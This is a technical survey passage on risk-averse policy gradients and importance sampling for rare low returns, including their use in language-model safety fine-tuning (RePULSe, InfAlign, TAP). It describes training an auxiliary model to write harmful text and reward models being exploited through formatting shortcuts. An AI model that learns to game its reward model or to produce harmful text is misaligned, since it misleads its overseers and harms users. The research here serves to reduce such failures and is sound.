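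If γ is too large, the objective is little more than the worst possible return, and a single run determines the gradient, as in the batch of four. The arithmetic can also break down. On Granados and Pacheco's grid, a fall costs 10, so at γ = 10 it is weighted by exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³, and the learned policy never reached the goal. Before training, one can calculate the effective sample size of a batch of risk-neutral runs for several values of γ. If it is close to 1 at the γ that expresses the intended preference, the learner needs a different way of sampling.

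## Learning a sampling distribution for rare low returns

A reward transformation changes how much a bad run counts once it is in the batch, but it doesn't make bad runs more likely to be sampled. The alternative is to draw runs from a proposal distribution that produces bad outcomes more often, and to multiply each run's contribution by its importance weight so that the averages still describe the original process.

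### One run in ten thousand

Suppose a machine has four parts that each fail independently with probability 0.1. The return is 0 if all four fail, which happens on average once in 10,000 runs, and 100 otherwise. At γ = 0.1 the certainty equivalent is 88.4.

If a learner draws 250 runs at a time, about 2.5 per cent of its batches contain a breakdown. In every other batch all returns are 100, so the estimated certainty equivalent is 100 and the gradient estimate is zero, whatever γ is. In a batch with one breakdown, the estimated certainty equivalent drops to 55.1. A larger γ would lower it further but would not make breakdowns more frequent. The share of runs that break down is an unbiased estimate of the breakdown probability p, but its relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(pN)), or about 6.3 for N = 250.

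If the simulator instead makes each part fail with probability 0.84, all four fail in about half of the runs. Each breakdown has the importance weight (0.1/0.84)⁴, about 0.0002, and the sum of these weights divided by 250 estimates p. The relative standard error falls to about 0.063, which plain sampling would need 2.5 million runs to match. An error of that size in p moves the certainty equivalent by about 0.4. To compute the estimate, the learner needs only the ratio 0.1/0.84 for each part, not p itself.

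This proposal distribution is suited only to estimating rare low returns. Batches drawn from it would give a useless estimate of the mean return. Runs in which no part fails make up 66 per cent of the original distribution, but 85 per cent of the new batches contain none. When such a run does appear, its importance weight is about 1,000.

### The best proposal contains the answer

To estimate Z = E[exp(−γ·return)] from runs τ drawn from a proposal Q, the learner averages exp(−γG(τ))·P(τ)/Q(τ), where P is the original distribution and G(τ) the return. The average is right for every Q that gives positive probability to all the runs that P does. The variance depends on Q. Since exp(−γG)·P equals Z·Q\*, where Q\* is the tilted distribution, each term equals Z·Q\*/Q, and its relative variance is

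Σ Q\*(τ)²/Q(τ) − 1

This is the χ² divergence of Q\* from Q. It is zero when Q = Q\* and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution Q\* is the zero-variance proposal. For the machine, sampling from P gives a relative variance of about 4,730 per run. Under Q\*, the machine breaks down in 69 per cent of runs and the relative variance is zero.

But the weight P/Q\* contains Z itself. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) makes the same point about estimating the probability of an event, where the best proposal is the original distribution conditioned on the event. The paper calls this result "somewhat useless".

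It is still a useful target. In a process that ends on its own, under a fixed policy, a learner can draw from it one move at a time, using the one-step tilts described earlier:

q(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · exp(−γr) · X(s′) / X(s)

where X(s) is the average of exp(−γ·return) from state s. Writing these down takes X in every state, not only at the start, so anyone who has the perfect sampler has already evaluated the policy. A rough guess at X, however, gives a usable sampler, whose runs improve the guess. Methods that repeat this loop go by the name of *adaptive importance sampling*.

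The formula also shows why the change of probabilities should depend on the state. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent markov chains* compares schemes that fix the altered probabilities in advance with schemes that adjust them during a run, likening the first to open-loop control and the second to feedback control. Fixed schemes are in general not asymptotically optimal.

A perfect sampler gives zero variance only for the estimate of Z. The policy gradient is an average of scores under the tilted distribution, and those scores still vary from run to run.

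### Learning the proposal in a Markov chain

Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, run this loop after every move of a single simulation. They estimate J(x), the expected total cost from state x until the chain reaches a terminal state. The probability of a rare event is the special case in which entering the rare set costs 1 and everything else costs nothing. After a move from x to y with cost g, the update is

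J(x) ← (1 − a)·J(x) + a·(g + J(y))·p(y | x)/q(y | x)

where a is the step size and q the current proposal. The algorithm then resets q(y | x) to p(y | x)·(g + J(y))/J(x), with a small floor so that the ratio p/q stays bounded, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Putting exp(−γr)·X(y) in place of g + J(y) gives the corresponding update for the exponential objective.

Ahamed and colleagues tested the method on two queues in series, where customers arrive at a rate of 0.04 and each server works at a rate of 0.48. They estimated the probability that the total number waiting reaches N before the network empties. They compared the method with two others that simulate many whole runs between updates. *Adaptive Monte Carlo* re-estimates J from every state, and the *cross-entropy method* sets each transition probability to its weighted frequency among the runs that reached the rare set. Both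 of these methods failed at N = 12 when they started from the original probabilities, so Ahamed and colleagues also started them from altered probabilities under which the queues tend to grow.

| N | True probability | Ahamed and colleagues | Adaptive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, original start | 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 seconds | no answer in 2 hours | no answer in 2 hours |
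| 12, altered start | the same | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 50, altered start | 6.03 × 10⁻⁵² | 36 seconds | 9 seconds | 3.11 × 10⁻⁵² after an hour |
| 100, altered start | 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 193 seconds | 306 seconds | no answer in 2 hours |
| 150, altered start | 2.19 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ | 612 seconds | 2,825 seconds | no answer in 2 hours |

The method of Ahamed and colleagues used the original start throughout. At N = 12, the cross-entropy method failed because none of its 385 million runs reached the threshold, so it had nothing to fit. Adaptive Monte Carlo also failed, because it saw almost no successes in its first round. Its update then prevented the network from emptying but did not steer the chain towards the threshold, and the next run had not ended after 8.9 billion moves.

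The result at N = 50 is more troubling because the cross-entropy method returned about half the true probability with a reported interval of well under 1 per cent. *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* (2010) proves that the method coincides with the zero-variance approach for rare events in Markov chains, and gives a condition under which the resulting estimator is logarithmically efficient. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (Meester, 2018) proves that the error of the natural adaptive algorithm shrinks exponentially for most problems with a Markov zero-variance proposal. Neither theorem guarantees that a finite number of runs will contain the event.

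For processes that never end, the tilt also describes how the process behaves when an unlikely bad outcome occurs. Borkar, Juneja and Kherani (2004), in *Performance analysis conditioned on rare events*, study a Markov chain conditioned on a rare event and learn its altered probabilities by solving the multiplicative Poisson equation, which is Howard and Matheson's eigenvalue equation for a fixed policy. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Akarapu (2006), in *A Simulation-Based Algorithm for Ergodic Control of Markov Chains*, state that a chain conditioned on a long-run average exceeding a threshold has the tilted transition probabilities, and that the threshold determines the coefficient.

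In the persistent two-state chain, the average reward is 1 per step. Runs of n steps that average only 0.5 look like runs of the chain tilted with γ = 0.064, and their probability falls roughly as exp(−0.015n). Someone who finds it hard to state a risk tolerance could therefore choose a long-run average that would count as a disaster and compute γ from it. Bhatnagar and colleagues use the conditioned chain to choose routes in a communication network, given that the rare event has occurred.

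### Resampling runs as they unfold

The *particle value function* of Maddison and colleagues needs no model of the tilted distribution. It simulates K trajectories in parallel. At each step, the algorithm weights every trajectory by exp(−γr), where r is its latest reward, and records the average weight Z_t. It then resamples K trajectories with probability proportional to their weights, which tends to copy those with low rewards and drop the others. The product of the Z_t is an unbiased estimate of E[exp(−γ·return)], and the particle value is the expectation of −(1/γ)·Σ log Z_t.

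Resampling helps when a disaster develops in stages and each stage lowers the reward as it happens. Suppose the machine's parts can fail only in sequence, each with probability 0.1 once the part before it has failed, and each failure immediately lowers the reward by 25. At γ = 0.2, a trajectory with a new failure has exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of one without. Among 100 trajectories, about ten lose the first part, and after resampling about 94 of the 100 are copies of those ten. The same happens at each later stage, so nearly every batch contains a complete breakdown, while 100 independent runs contain one only 1 per cent of the time. Resampling would not help if the whole loss arrived in one step, because it can only copy what has already happened.

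Many rounds of copying also leave most of the K trajectories descended from a few ancestors, so their early histories are nearly identical and give the learner little information about early actions. Maddison and colleagues note that particle estimates of this kind of gradient have a high mean squared error when runs are long.

Their experiment used a deterministic grid of 4 by 12 squares with a reward of +100 for the goal, −100 for the cliff and −1 for other moves. Risk-seeking agents with four trajectories learned to reach the goal, while the ordinary policy gradient never did, even with 64 independent agents. VIMCO, which weights independent runs only at the end, failed with three trajectories at a setting where the particle method sometimes succeeded, but it was more reliable than the particle method when it had enough trajectories. The experiment shows that resampling can find rare successes.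 Rare losses in a random environment are a different problem, because an agent cannot reliably reproduce them through its choice of actions.

### Discarded runs under conditional value at risk

Most work on sampling for risk-averse policy gradients uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of returns. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived its gradient:

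∇CVaR = E[ (G − ν) · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) | G ≤ ν ]

where ν is the α-quantile of the return. A short way to see it is to start from the earlier threshold formula, η − (1/α)·E[max(η − G, 0)], which CVaR maximises over η. At the maximum a small change in η has no effect, so one can differentiate with η fixed at ν.

The algorithm simulates N runs, sorts them by return, keeps the worst αN and weights each by how far its return falls below the α-quantile. An ordinary policy gradient can use any constant baseline, but this one must use the quantile. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which leaving it out makes the error arbitrarily large. Because the quantile is estimated, the gradient estimate has a bias that shrinks like 1/√N.

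A Tetris player was trained to maximise CVaR on 1,000 games per update with α = 0.05, after the scores were changed so that clearing four lines at once scored 16 and clearing one scored 1. Its average score was lower than the ordinary player's, but it did better in its worst 5 per cent of games. It avoided deep wells in the board, which score highly when a long piece arrives but are dangerous until then. With α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, importance sampling made learning more than twice as fast. Without importance sampling, each update at that setting uses only the two worst games, and the better of the two is the quantile and so has a weight of zero, which leaves one game to determine the update.

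CVaR at the 1 per cent level gives zero weight to 99 per cent of the runs, so the learner throws them away. *Return Capping* (2025) uses a reward transformation that keeps all the runs and replaces every return above a cap with the cap. It proves that this is equivalent to the CVaR problem if the cap is set correctly. The learner can then imitate its good runs as well as avoid its bad ones, but a breakdown with probability 1 in 10,000 still appears in only 2.5 per cent of batches of 250 runs.

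Discarding the better runs can stop learning. If the worst returns in a batch are all equal, they all equal the quantile, and the gradient is zero. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that analyses often overlook this because they assume continuous rewards. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *blindness to success*. They prove that if the worst 25 per cent of returns are identical, a learner with α = 0.05 and 400 runs per batch has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping this plateau within a million updates.

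### Choosing harder environment settings

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR, samples difficult conditions more often. It assumes that the experimenter controls some settings of the environment, such as how often a hazard occurs. Each update goes through four steps:

1. Draw 400 episodes, 80 with settings from the original distribution and 320 with settings from the current proposal.
2. Find a threshold return. It is the α-quantile of the 80 original episodes or the 20 per cent quantile under the proposal, whichever is higher, so that there are always enough episodes to learn from.
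3. Refit the proposal to the settings of the episodes below the threshold, using importance weights. This is the cross-entropy method, and it minimises KL(target‖proposal), where the target is the worst α of the original distribution.
4. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient.

An episode's weight is the probability of its settings under the original distribution divided by their probability under the sampling distribution. The other factors, including the unknown dynamics, are the same under both and cancel. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst α fraction of episodes would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its original value, or at least a hundredfold reduction at α = 0.01. CeSoR achieves a smaller reduction because its family of proposal distributions usually can't reproduce the tail exactly.

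To prevent blindness to success, CeSoR also starts training at the risk-neutral level α = 1 and gradually lowers α to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. Greenberg and colleagues call this *soft risk*.

| Task | α | Risk-neutral policy gradient | Standard CVaR gradient | CeSoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a guard | 0.05 | takes the short, guarded path | fails to learn the long path | takes the long, safe path |
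| Following an erratic driver | 0.01 | rare accidents | worse CVaR than the risk-neutral policy | CVaR cost 28 per cent lower than the baselines |
| Allocating servers | 0.01 | 4 servers by default | 8 servers at all times | 5 servers, more at peaks |

In the maze, a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and then reduces the return by 32 on average, so the short path has the better mean return and the long path has the better CVaR. Under the standard CVaR gradient, up to half of the training episodes took the long path, but none of them was among the worst 5 per cent. In most updates, all the worst episodes had timed out with the same return of −32. CeSoR without soft risk had the same problem, and CeSoR without the proposal learned the short path. This ablation is the best evidence here that a proposal adds something that changing the weights does not, though it comes from one small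 maze built to show the problem.

In the driving task, the leading car makes an emergency stop with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so about 4 per cent of episodes contain one. The proposal learned to produce more turns and emergency stops, and the average return of its episodes came close to that of the worst 1 per cent under the original settings. The server task was harder because the proposal could raise the frequency of peak loads only through a binomial distribution, which is a poor fit when the aim is exactly one peak per episode. CeSoR still improved the CVaR, but the proposal did not shift when the refitting quantile was 30 per cent instead of 20.

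### How proposals fail

Importance weights multiply along a run, so small changes to the probabilities at every step can make the weights useless. If a run contains 100 fair coin flips and the proposal makes heads come up with probability 0.6, the average squared weight is 1.0417¹⁰⁰, or about 59. For estimating an average that doesn't depend on the coins, 250 weighted runs are then about as precise as four unweighted runs. With 200 flips, they are less precise than one. The update of Ahamed and colleagues avoids this product by using the ratio for one move at a time, but it must store a value for every state.

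A proposal can also miss some of the bad outcomes. Suppose the breakdown with probability 1 in 10,000 can happen in two equally likely ways, and the proposal covers only one. Half of its runs have that breakdown and the other half come from the original distribution. More than 99 per cent of batches of 250 then contain no breakdown of the other kind. The estimate from these batches is about 0.00005, half the true probability, with an apparent relative error of 6 per cent. In the remaining batches, a single run of weight 2 raises the estimate to 80 times the true probability. The true relative standard error is 6.3, the same as with plain sampling, but a batch without the missed breakdown shows no sign of it. The cross-entropy method's wrong answer at N = 50 looks like this kind of error.

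Minimising KL(target‖proposal), as CeSoR does, discourages the proposal from missing kinds of failure, because this divergence is infinite if the proposal gives no probability to part of the target. The reverse divergence, KL(proposal‖target), can stay small even if the proposal covers only one kind of failure. The fit still relies on samples, so it leaves out any kind of failure that hasn't occurred in them. CeSoR's 80 episodes with the original settings make it less likely that the fit misses fairly common failures, but do little for those with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

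To sample low returns more often, a learner must control some of the probabilities that produce them. It can always sample its own actions differently, because it knows the probabilities its policy gives them. Making a part fail or another car brake more often requires a simulator, or at least a choice of the conditions under which data are collected. Greenberg and colleagues suggest collecting driving data at the more dangerous hours of the day. A company could do this on real roads, although it couldn't make the car in front brake suddenly. If the adjustable settings affect only part of the randomness, changing the proposal distribution leaves the rest unchanged.

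The last drawback is the memory and computing time that the proposal requires. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that adaptive importance sampling has to store transition probabilities, which rules out very large state spaces. Ahamed and colleagues write that storage makes their method hard to use on a network of five queues with N = 50, which has about 3.2 million states. A neural network can replace the table of probabilities, but then there are two models to train and sample from. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained a second language model as the proposal, which roughly doubled the computing time.

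### The same objective or another one

With exact importance weights, a proposal does not change the objective, only the noise in its estimates. Several of the methods above do change the objective. Soft risk deliberately optimises a milder CVaR, then returns to the intended one for the last fifth of training. A particle value with finite K also defines a different objective. It equals the mean return when K = 1, whatever γ is, and approaches the exponential objective as K grows, so K acts as a second setting for risk. Maddison and colleagues leave open whether the value changes monotonically with K.

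Clipping the weights is a less obvious departure. CeSoR keeps them between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If all bad runs have the same small weight, clipping only rescales the gradient. If the weights differ, a learner that clips them treats very rare conditions as merely uncommon. In the machine example, clipping would raise the weight from 0.0002 to 0.2 and the estimated probability of a breakdown from 0.0001 to 0.1. The learned policy may still be good, but it would be trained for a machine that breaks down far more often than the real one.

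Without the importance weights, the learner maximises the average return under a distribution that makes low returns more likely than they are. Even with the tilted distribution, this does not recover the exponential objective, because it omits the penalty for changing the probabilities. At γ = 0.0081, the exponential objective values a sure 50 and a 60 per cent chance of 100 equally, but the learner would value the gamble at 40 and always choose the sure 50.

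## Transformed rewards and learned proposals in language-model training

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. A *reward model*, usually a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives the completed text a single score. All earlier rewards are zero.

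### One reward, and no chance outside the model

Because the return is a single reward, transforming the reward is the same as transforming the return, and the learner has no earlier rewards to track. For a given prompt, the only randomness comes from the model's sampling, so writing a text amounts to a single decision.

A policy that always writes the highest-scoring text for a prompt has the highest certainty equivalent for every γ, so risk sensitivity can't change which policy is best, but it can change how training reaches that policy. Jiang, Huang and colleagues used the exponential objective with a negative γ to train models on mathematics problems in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025). In a toy problem with 100 actions, they started the policy close to an action worth 0.6, while another action was worth 1. The risk-neutral learner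 stayed at 0.6, and learners with γ at −4 or below reached 1. When answers are either right or wrong, γ = −4 makes a small gain in accuracy count about 14 times as much on a problem the model solves 5 per cent of the time as on one it solves 95 per cent of the time. On six mathematics benchmarks, their models became more likely to get at least one of several attempts right, without losing accuracy on single attempts.

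Most training runs also subtract a penalty, c times the KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the text fluent. As in KL-regularised control, the best policy then gives each text a probability proportional to p₀·exp(r/c), where p₀ is its probability under the starting model and r is its reward. Replacing r with a transformed reward u changes this to p₀·exp(u/c), so with the penalty a transformation does change the best policy.

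### The arbitrary zero of a reward model

In the usual reward model, people prefer the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of −5 may mean different things on different prompts. Such shifts don't affect ordinary training, but they do affect training on most nonlinear functions of the score.

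Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, remove the shift by choosing a reference answer for each prompt, with score r_ref, and training on

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here u is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the text to the reference. If a good text is one that people would prefer to the reference, then with this u and c = 1 the best policy is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being good. Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by about 1.01.

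The function is concave but, unusually, most averse to risk at high rewards. Its local risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals σ(r − r_ref), which is close to 1 for texts far above the reference and close to 0 for texts far below it. The transformation therefore removes most of the incentive to push high scores higher, but it is almost risk-neutral among very low-scoring texts.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account. At matched KL divergence from the starting model, models trained on the transformed reward produced fewer very high and very low scores than models trained on the raw reward. They also won more comparisons with the starting model, as judged by two other models, and relied less on shortcuts such as formatting everything as a list. Neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid helped on its own. When there are several reward models, Wang and colleagues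 add up the transformed scores, which favours texts that are good in every respect over texts that offset a failure in one respect with a high score in another.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) replace each score with a rank. An answer's *calibrated reward* q is the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, estimated from 100 samples. They then transform q with an exponential, −exp(−γq) for a risk-averse learner. They design for an attacker who asks the same question N times and keeps the worst answer. They computed the ideal transformation for this case numerically and found that γ = 5 comes close to it for N = 2 and γ = 10 for N = 4. On harmlessness data, the exponential improved on the best existing method by up to 5 per cent, measured by how often the worst of four answers beat the starting model's worst of four.

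Ranks remove the arbitrary zero, but also the size of a failure. The worst text has a rank near 0 whether it is slightly worse than the others or catastrophic. At γ = 10, no text can have more than about 10 times the average exponential weight, so a text with probability 1 in 10,000 under the starting model gets at most about a thousandth of the total weight. This weighting is suitable for an attacker with four tries, but not for rare disasters.

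Zhao and colleagues use a transformation that does magnify disasters:

r − α·exp(−γr)

(They write β for γ.) This is a one-switch utility, which becomes nearly linear at high scores. With α = 3 and γ = 0.3, a score of 5 becomes 4.3, a score of 0 becomes −3, and a score of −5 becomes −18.4. The transformation depends on where the reward model's zero falls, which is arbitrary. If the reward model added 5 to every score on some prompt, the extra penalty on a text that had scored −5 would fall from 13.4 to 3.

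They also tried subtracting a fixed α from every text that scores below a threshold. In expectation, this maximises the average reward minus α times the probability of falling below the threshold. The two transformations performed similarly on their small model. A penalty on scores below −3 reduced scores below −5 more than a penalty that started at −5, which they attribute to generalisation. (They print these thresholds without the minus signs.)

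### Training on the worst texts in a batch

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) leave the scores unchanged and discard the higher-scoring texts, following the conditional value at risk methods of Tamar and colleagues and Greenberg and colleagues. They start from a model already fine-tuned on good examples and use the soft-risk schedule, which begins with whole batches, so that the model still learns from successful texts.

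The experiments trained GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three seeds. The gains on the two toxicity tasks were smaller, but they far exceeded the variation between seeds. The risk-averse model was slightly worse at predicting well-written text. One run with the larger GPT-J model, which has 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

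*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this objective as the conditional value at risk within each prompt, averaged over prompts. The algorithm of Chaudhary and colleagues instead selects the lowest returns from a batch that mixes prompts. Most of what it keeps comes from hard prompts, so it mainly improves the model on difficult inputs. It does much less to prevent a low-return text that the model writes once in 10,000 tries on an ordinary prompt, because the batch rarely contains such a text.

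### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues address that problem with a learned proposal. Their method, RePULSe, trains two language models at once: the model p that people will use, and a proposal q whose job is to write low-scoring texts. For each prompt, the target is the tilted distribution

Q\*(text) ∝ p(text) · exp(−γr(text))

which favours texts that score badly but that p might plausibly write. One round of training goes as follows:

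1. Draw several texts from q and give each the importance weight p·exp(−γr)/q, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.
2. Use the weighted texts to move q closer to Q\*.
3. Draw several texts from p and compute the ordinary policy gradient.
4. Update p with that gradient, minus α times the weighted average of ∇log p over the texts from q.

Written out, the update to p follows

E_p[(r − b)·∇log p] − α·E_Q\*[∇log p]

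where b is a baseline. The first term raises the average reward, and the second directly lowers the probability of the texts that the proposal has found.

Zhao and colleagues train q by minimising KL(Q\*‖q), as Greenberg and colleagues' sampler does, so that the proposal covers many kinds of bad text. A simpler loss for the same divergence created a feedback loop, because when all the texts drawn for a prompt were identical, the update made that text still more likely. The loss they chose makes no update in that case. They also tried training p on the texts from Q\* as an ordinary policy-gradient batch, weighting each text by its score minus the average score. Since nearly all those texts are bad, this raised the probability of the least bad ones, and p soon learned to write them.

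### The identity with a reward transformation

Suppose p serves as its own proposal. Zhao and colleagues show that the update then becomes

E_p[(r − (α/Z)·exp(−γr) − b)·∇log p], with Z = E_p[exp(−γr)]

which is an ordinary policy gradient on a transformed reward. The factor α/Z depends on the prompt and on the current model. For a single prompt one could absorb Z into α, but not for many prompts at once. Their baseline r − α·exp(−γr) comes from dropping Z.

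The extra term also has a direct interpretation, whatever the proposal. By the same steps as in the exponential policy gradient,

E_Q\*[∇log p] = ∇Z/Z = ∇log E_p[exp(−γr)]

Subtracting α times this gradient is the same as maximising −α·log E_p[exp(−γr)], which is αγ times the exponential certainty equivalent. With exact samples from Q\*, RePULSe therefore maximises, for each prompt,

mean reward + αγ · certainty equivalent of the reward

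and averages the result over prompts. Howard and Matheson's objective is thus part of the method. The proposal changes which texts the learner sees but leaves this objective as it is.

The plain baseline has no logarithm, which makes a large difference for rare failures. Suppose a prompt produces a text scoring −5 with a small probability and texts scoring 2 otherwise. The table shows how much each objective gains when the bad text becomes ten times rarer, with settings in the ranges that Zhao and colleagues found best.

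| Probability of the bad text | Average reward | r − α·exp(−γr), α = 1, γ = 1 | RePULSe's objective, α = 0.1, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.0063 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.00063 | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.000063 | 0.0014 | 0.23 |

As the bad text becomes less probable, the incentive to remove it shrinks in the first two objectives but stays the same in the third. At γ = 10, the certainty equivalent is close to the worst score plus log(1/probability)/γ, so each tenfold reduction in probability is worth α·log 10. This is useful if a one-in-a-million failure still matters. Otherwise it is wasteful, because the objective keeps rewarding the learner for suppressing texts that no user will see.

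The logarithm also keeps the arbitrary zero point of the scores from affecting the gradient. By the delta property, adding a constant to all scores on a prompt adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent. The same shift changes what the plain baseline learns.

Although p and a learned q aim at the same objective, p is a poor source of samples. Suppose five texts from p score 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. At γ = 10, the text that scores 2 gets more than 99.9 per cent of the rescaled weight. None of the five is bad, so the extra term lowers the probability of an acceptable text.

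### What the experiments found

The first test used DistilGPT2, a small model, with a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens, short enough for Zhao and colleagues to calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended far lower, with almost the same average reward. Similar rewards would be expected because, without a KL penalty, a high average reward and a low probability of offensive words need not conflict. With a strong KL penalty, RePULSe still had the better trade-off between them.

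The other two tests trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful answers.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| A bad text scores | below −5 | below −7 |
| KL penalty coefficient c | 0.2 | 2 |
| Seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test texts per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The baselines were two ordinary policy-gradient methods, the plain transformation, and a version of RePULSe that used p itself as the proposal. RePULSe draws two sets of texts per round, so to keep the number of samples equal, the baselines made four passes through the prompts and RePULSe made two. The baselines therefore made twice as many updates to p.

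Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of a bad text against the average return, including the KL penalty, for many configurations of each method. In the first setting, RePULSe improved on the other methods' best trade-offs where bad texts were rarest. In the second, it also improved on their best trade-offs. Its lead was larger when all methods made the same number of updates. Replacing the probability of a bad text with the average score of the worst texts gave similar results. RePULSe's models also appeared to resist an automated attack on ten held-out prompts better than the other methods' models did.

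The comparison with p as its own proposal is the most informative, since both methods have the same objective and differ only in where the low-scoring texts come from. The comparison with the plain transformation changes both the objective and the sampling. Both comparisons depend on few events. In the first setting, the worst 0.01 per cent of texts had scores similar to those below the threshold, which is five of the 50,000 test texts per seed. The scores come from the same reward model used in training, so the tests can't detect harmful texts that this model misses.

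The KL penalties suggest that the two settings test different things. In the first setting, the ordinary optimum would cut the odds of a text scoring −5 relative to one scoring 2 by a factor of exp(35), about 10¹⁵. The bad texts that remained probably come more from incomplete training, or from a small network that can't treat every prompt separately, than from a fault in the average-reward objective. In the second setting, the optimum would cut the odds of a text scoring −7 relative to one scoring 5 by a factor of only about 400. Bad texts can then remain even after perfect training on average reward, so a different objective can help more.

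### Limits

The largest model in these tests had about a billion parameters and wrote at most 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be harder at larger scale, because a model that rarely writes bad texts gives the proposal little to learn from. Adaptive importance sampling had the same difficulty when it started from the original probabilities.

The result also depends on training being close to convergence, where extra updates to p help little. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly strong KL penalties partly for that reason. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could beat competitors that made the same number of updates, but it remained far behind those that made twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake those competitors too with enough computing power, but they did not test this.

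The method also produces a model trained to write harmful text. Zhao and colleagues consider the danger small for their weak models but serious if someone steals or releases a capable proposal model. They note that anyone could get a similar result by training on the negated reward, so the method adds little new capability for misuse.

### Measuring and constraining the tail

A proposal can also be used only for measurement. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by steering its internal activations, samples from that version and corrects with importance weights. With 500 samples, it estimates the probability of unsafe texts that occur about once in 10,000 outputs. The chance of seeing even one such text in 500 ordinary samples is about 5 per cent. This method would suit checks on trained models, since a test set of 50,000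 texts contains so few failures.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the tail of the cost distribution instead of transforming the reward. Earlier work limited the expected cost of harmful answers, which lets many harmless answers offset a terrible one. The new method compares cost distributions quantile by quantile, with adjustable weights on the quantiles. Its models were more harmless than those trained with the expected-cost limit and about as helpful.

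### Agents that face hidden hazards

When a model acts in the world, the same actions can earn different rewards because of chance outside the model. In the tasks that Dong and colleagues study, each run draws a state that the request does not reveal, and in a few runs this state makes it harmful to act without checking first. Even a perfect agent must choose between a safe option and a gamble, so its attitude to risk affects which policy is best.

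Their method, TAP, modifies GRPO, a common training algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's mean. TAP applies the exponential weights of the risk-averse policy gradient to these standardised rewards, with γ = 2. With raw rewards, the effect of γ would depend on the spread of rewards in the group. As training made the answers more alike, the spread would shrink and the learner would move back towards risk neutrality.

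Standardising prevents this drift, but it makes the coefficient per unit of reward equal to 2 divided by the group's standard deviation, which differs between prompts and changes during training. TAP therefore does not maximise the certainty equivalent of the reward for any fixed γ. Standardising also discards how bad a failure is. If one answer in a group of eight fails and the rest score equally well, the failure lies 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, whatever its reward. Dong and colleagues use this to explain why multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8 did little for GRPO, but it applies to TAP too. TAP does change the balance between groups. The failed answer's weight, relative to the weights in a group split evenly between checking and acting safely, is about 2.7 times as large under TAP as under GRPO.

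On two of the three benchmarks, the hazard occurs in 10 per cent of runs at deployment. During training, Dong and colleagues make it occur in 40 per cent of runs and reweight the results, which amounts to setting the proposal distribution by hand. They can do this because they control the simulated environment. For SafeTask and CAPE-Bench, the table gives the percentage of hazardous runs that ended in harm and the percentage of safe runs in which the agent completed the task.

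| Model and benchmark | Harm, untrained | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 | 84.6 | 74.6 |

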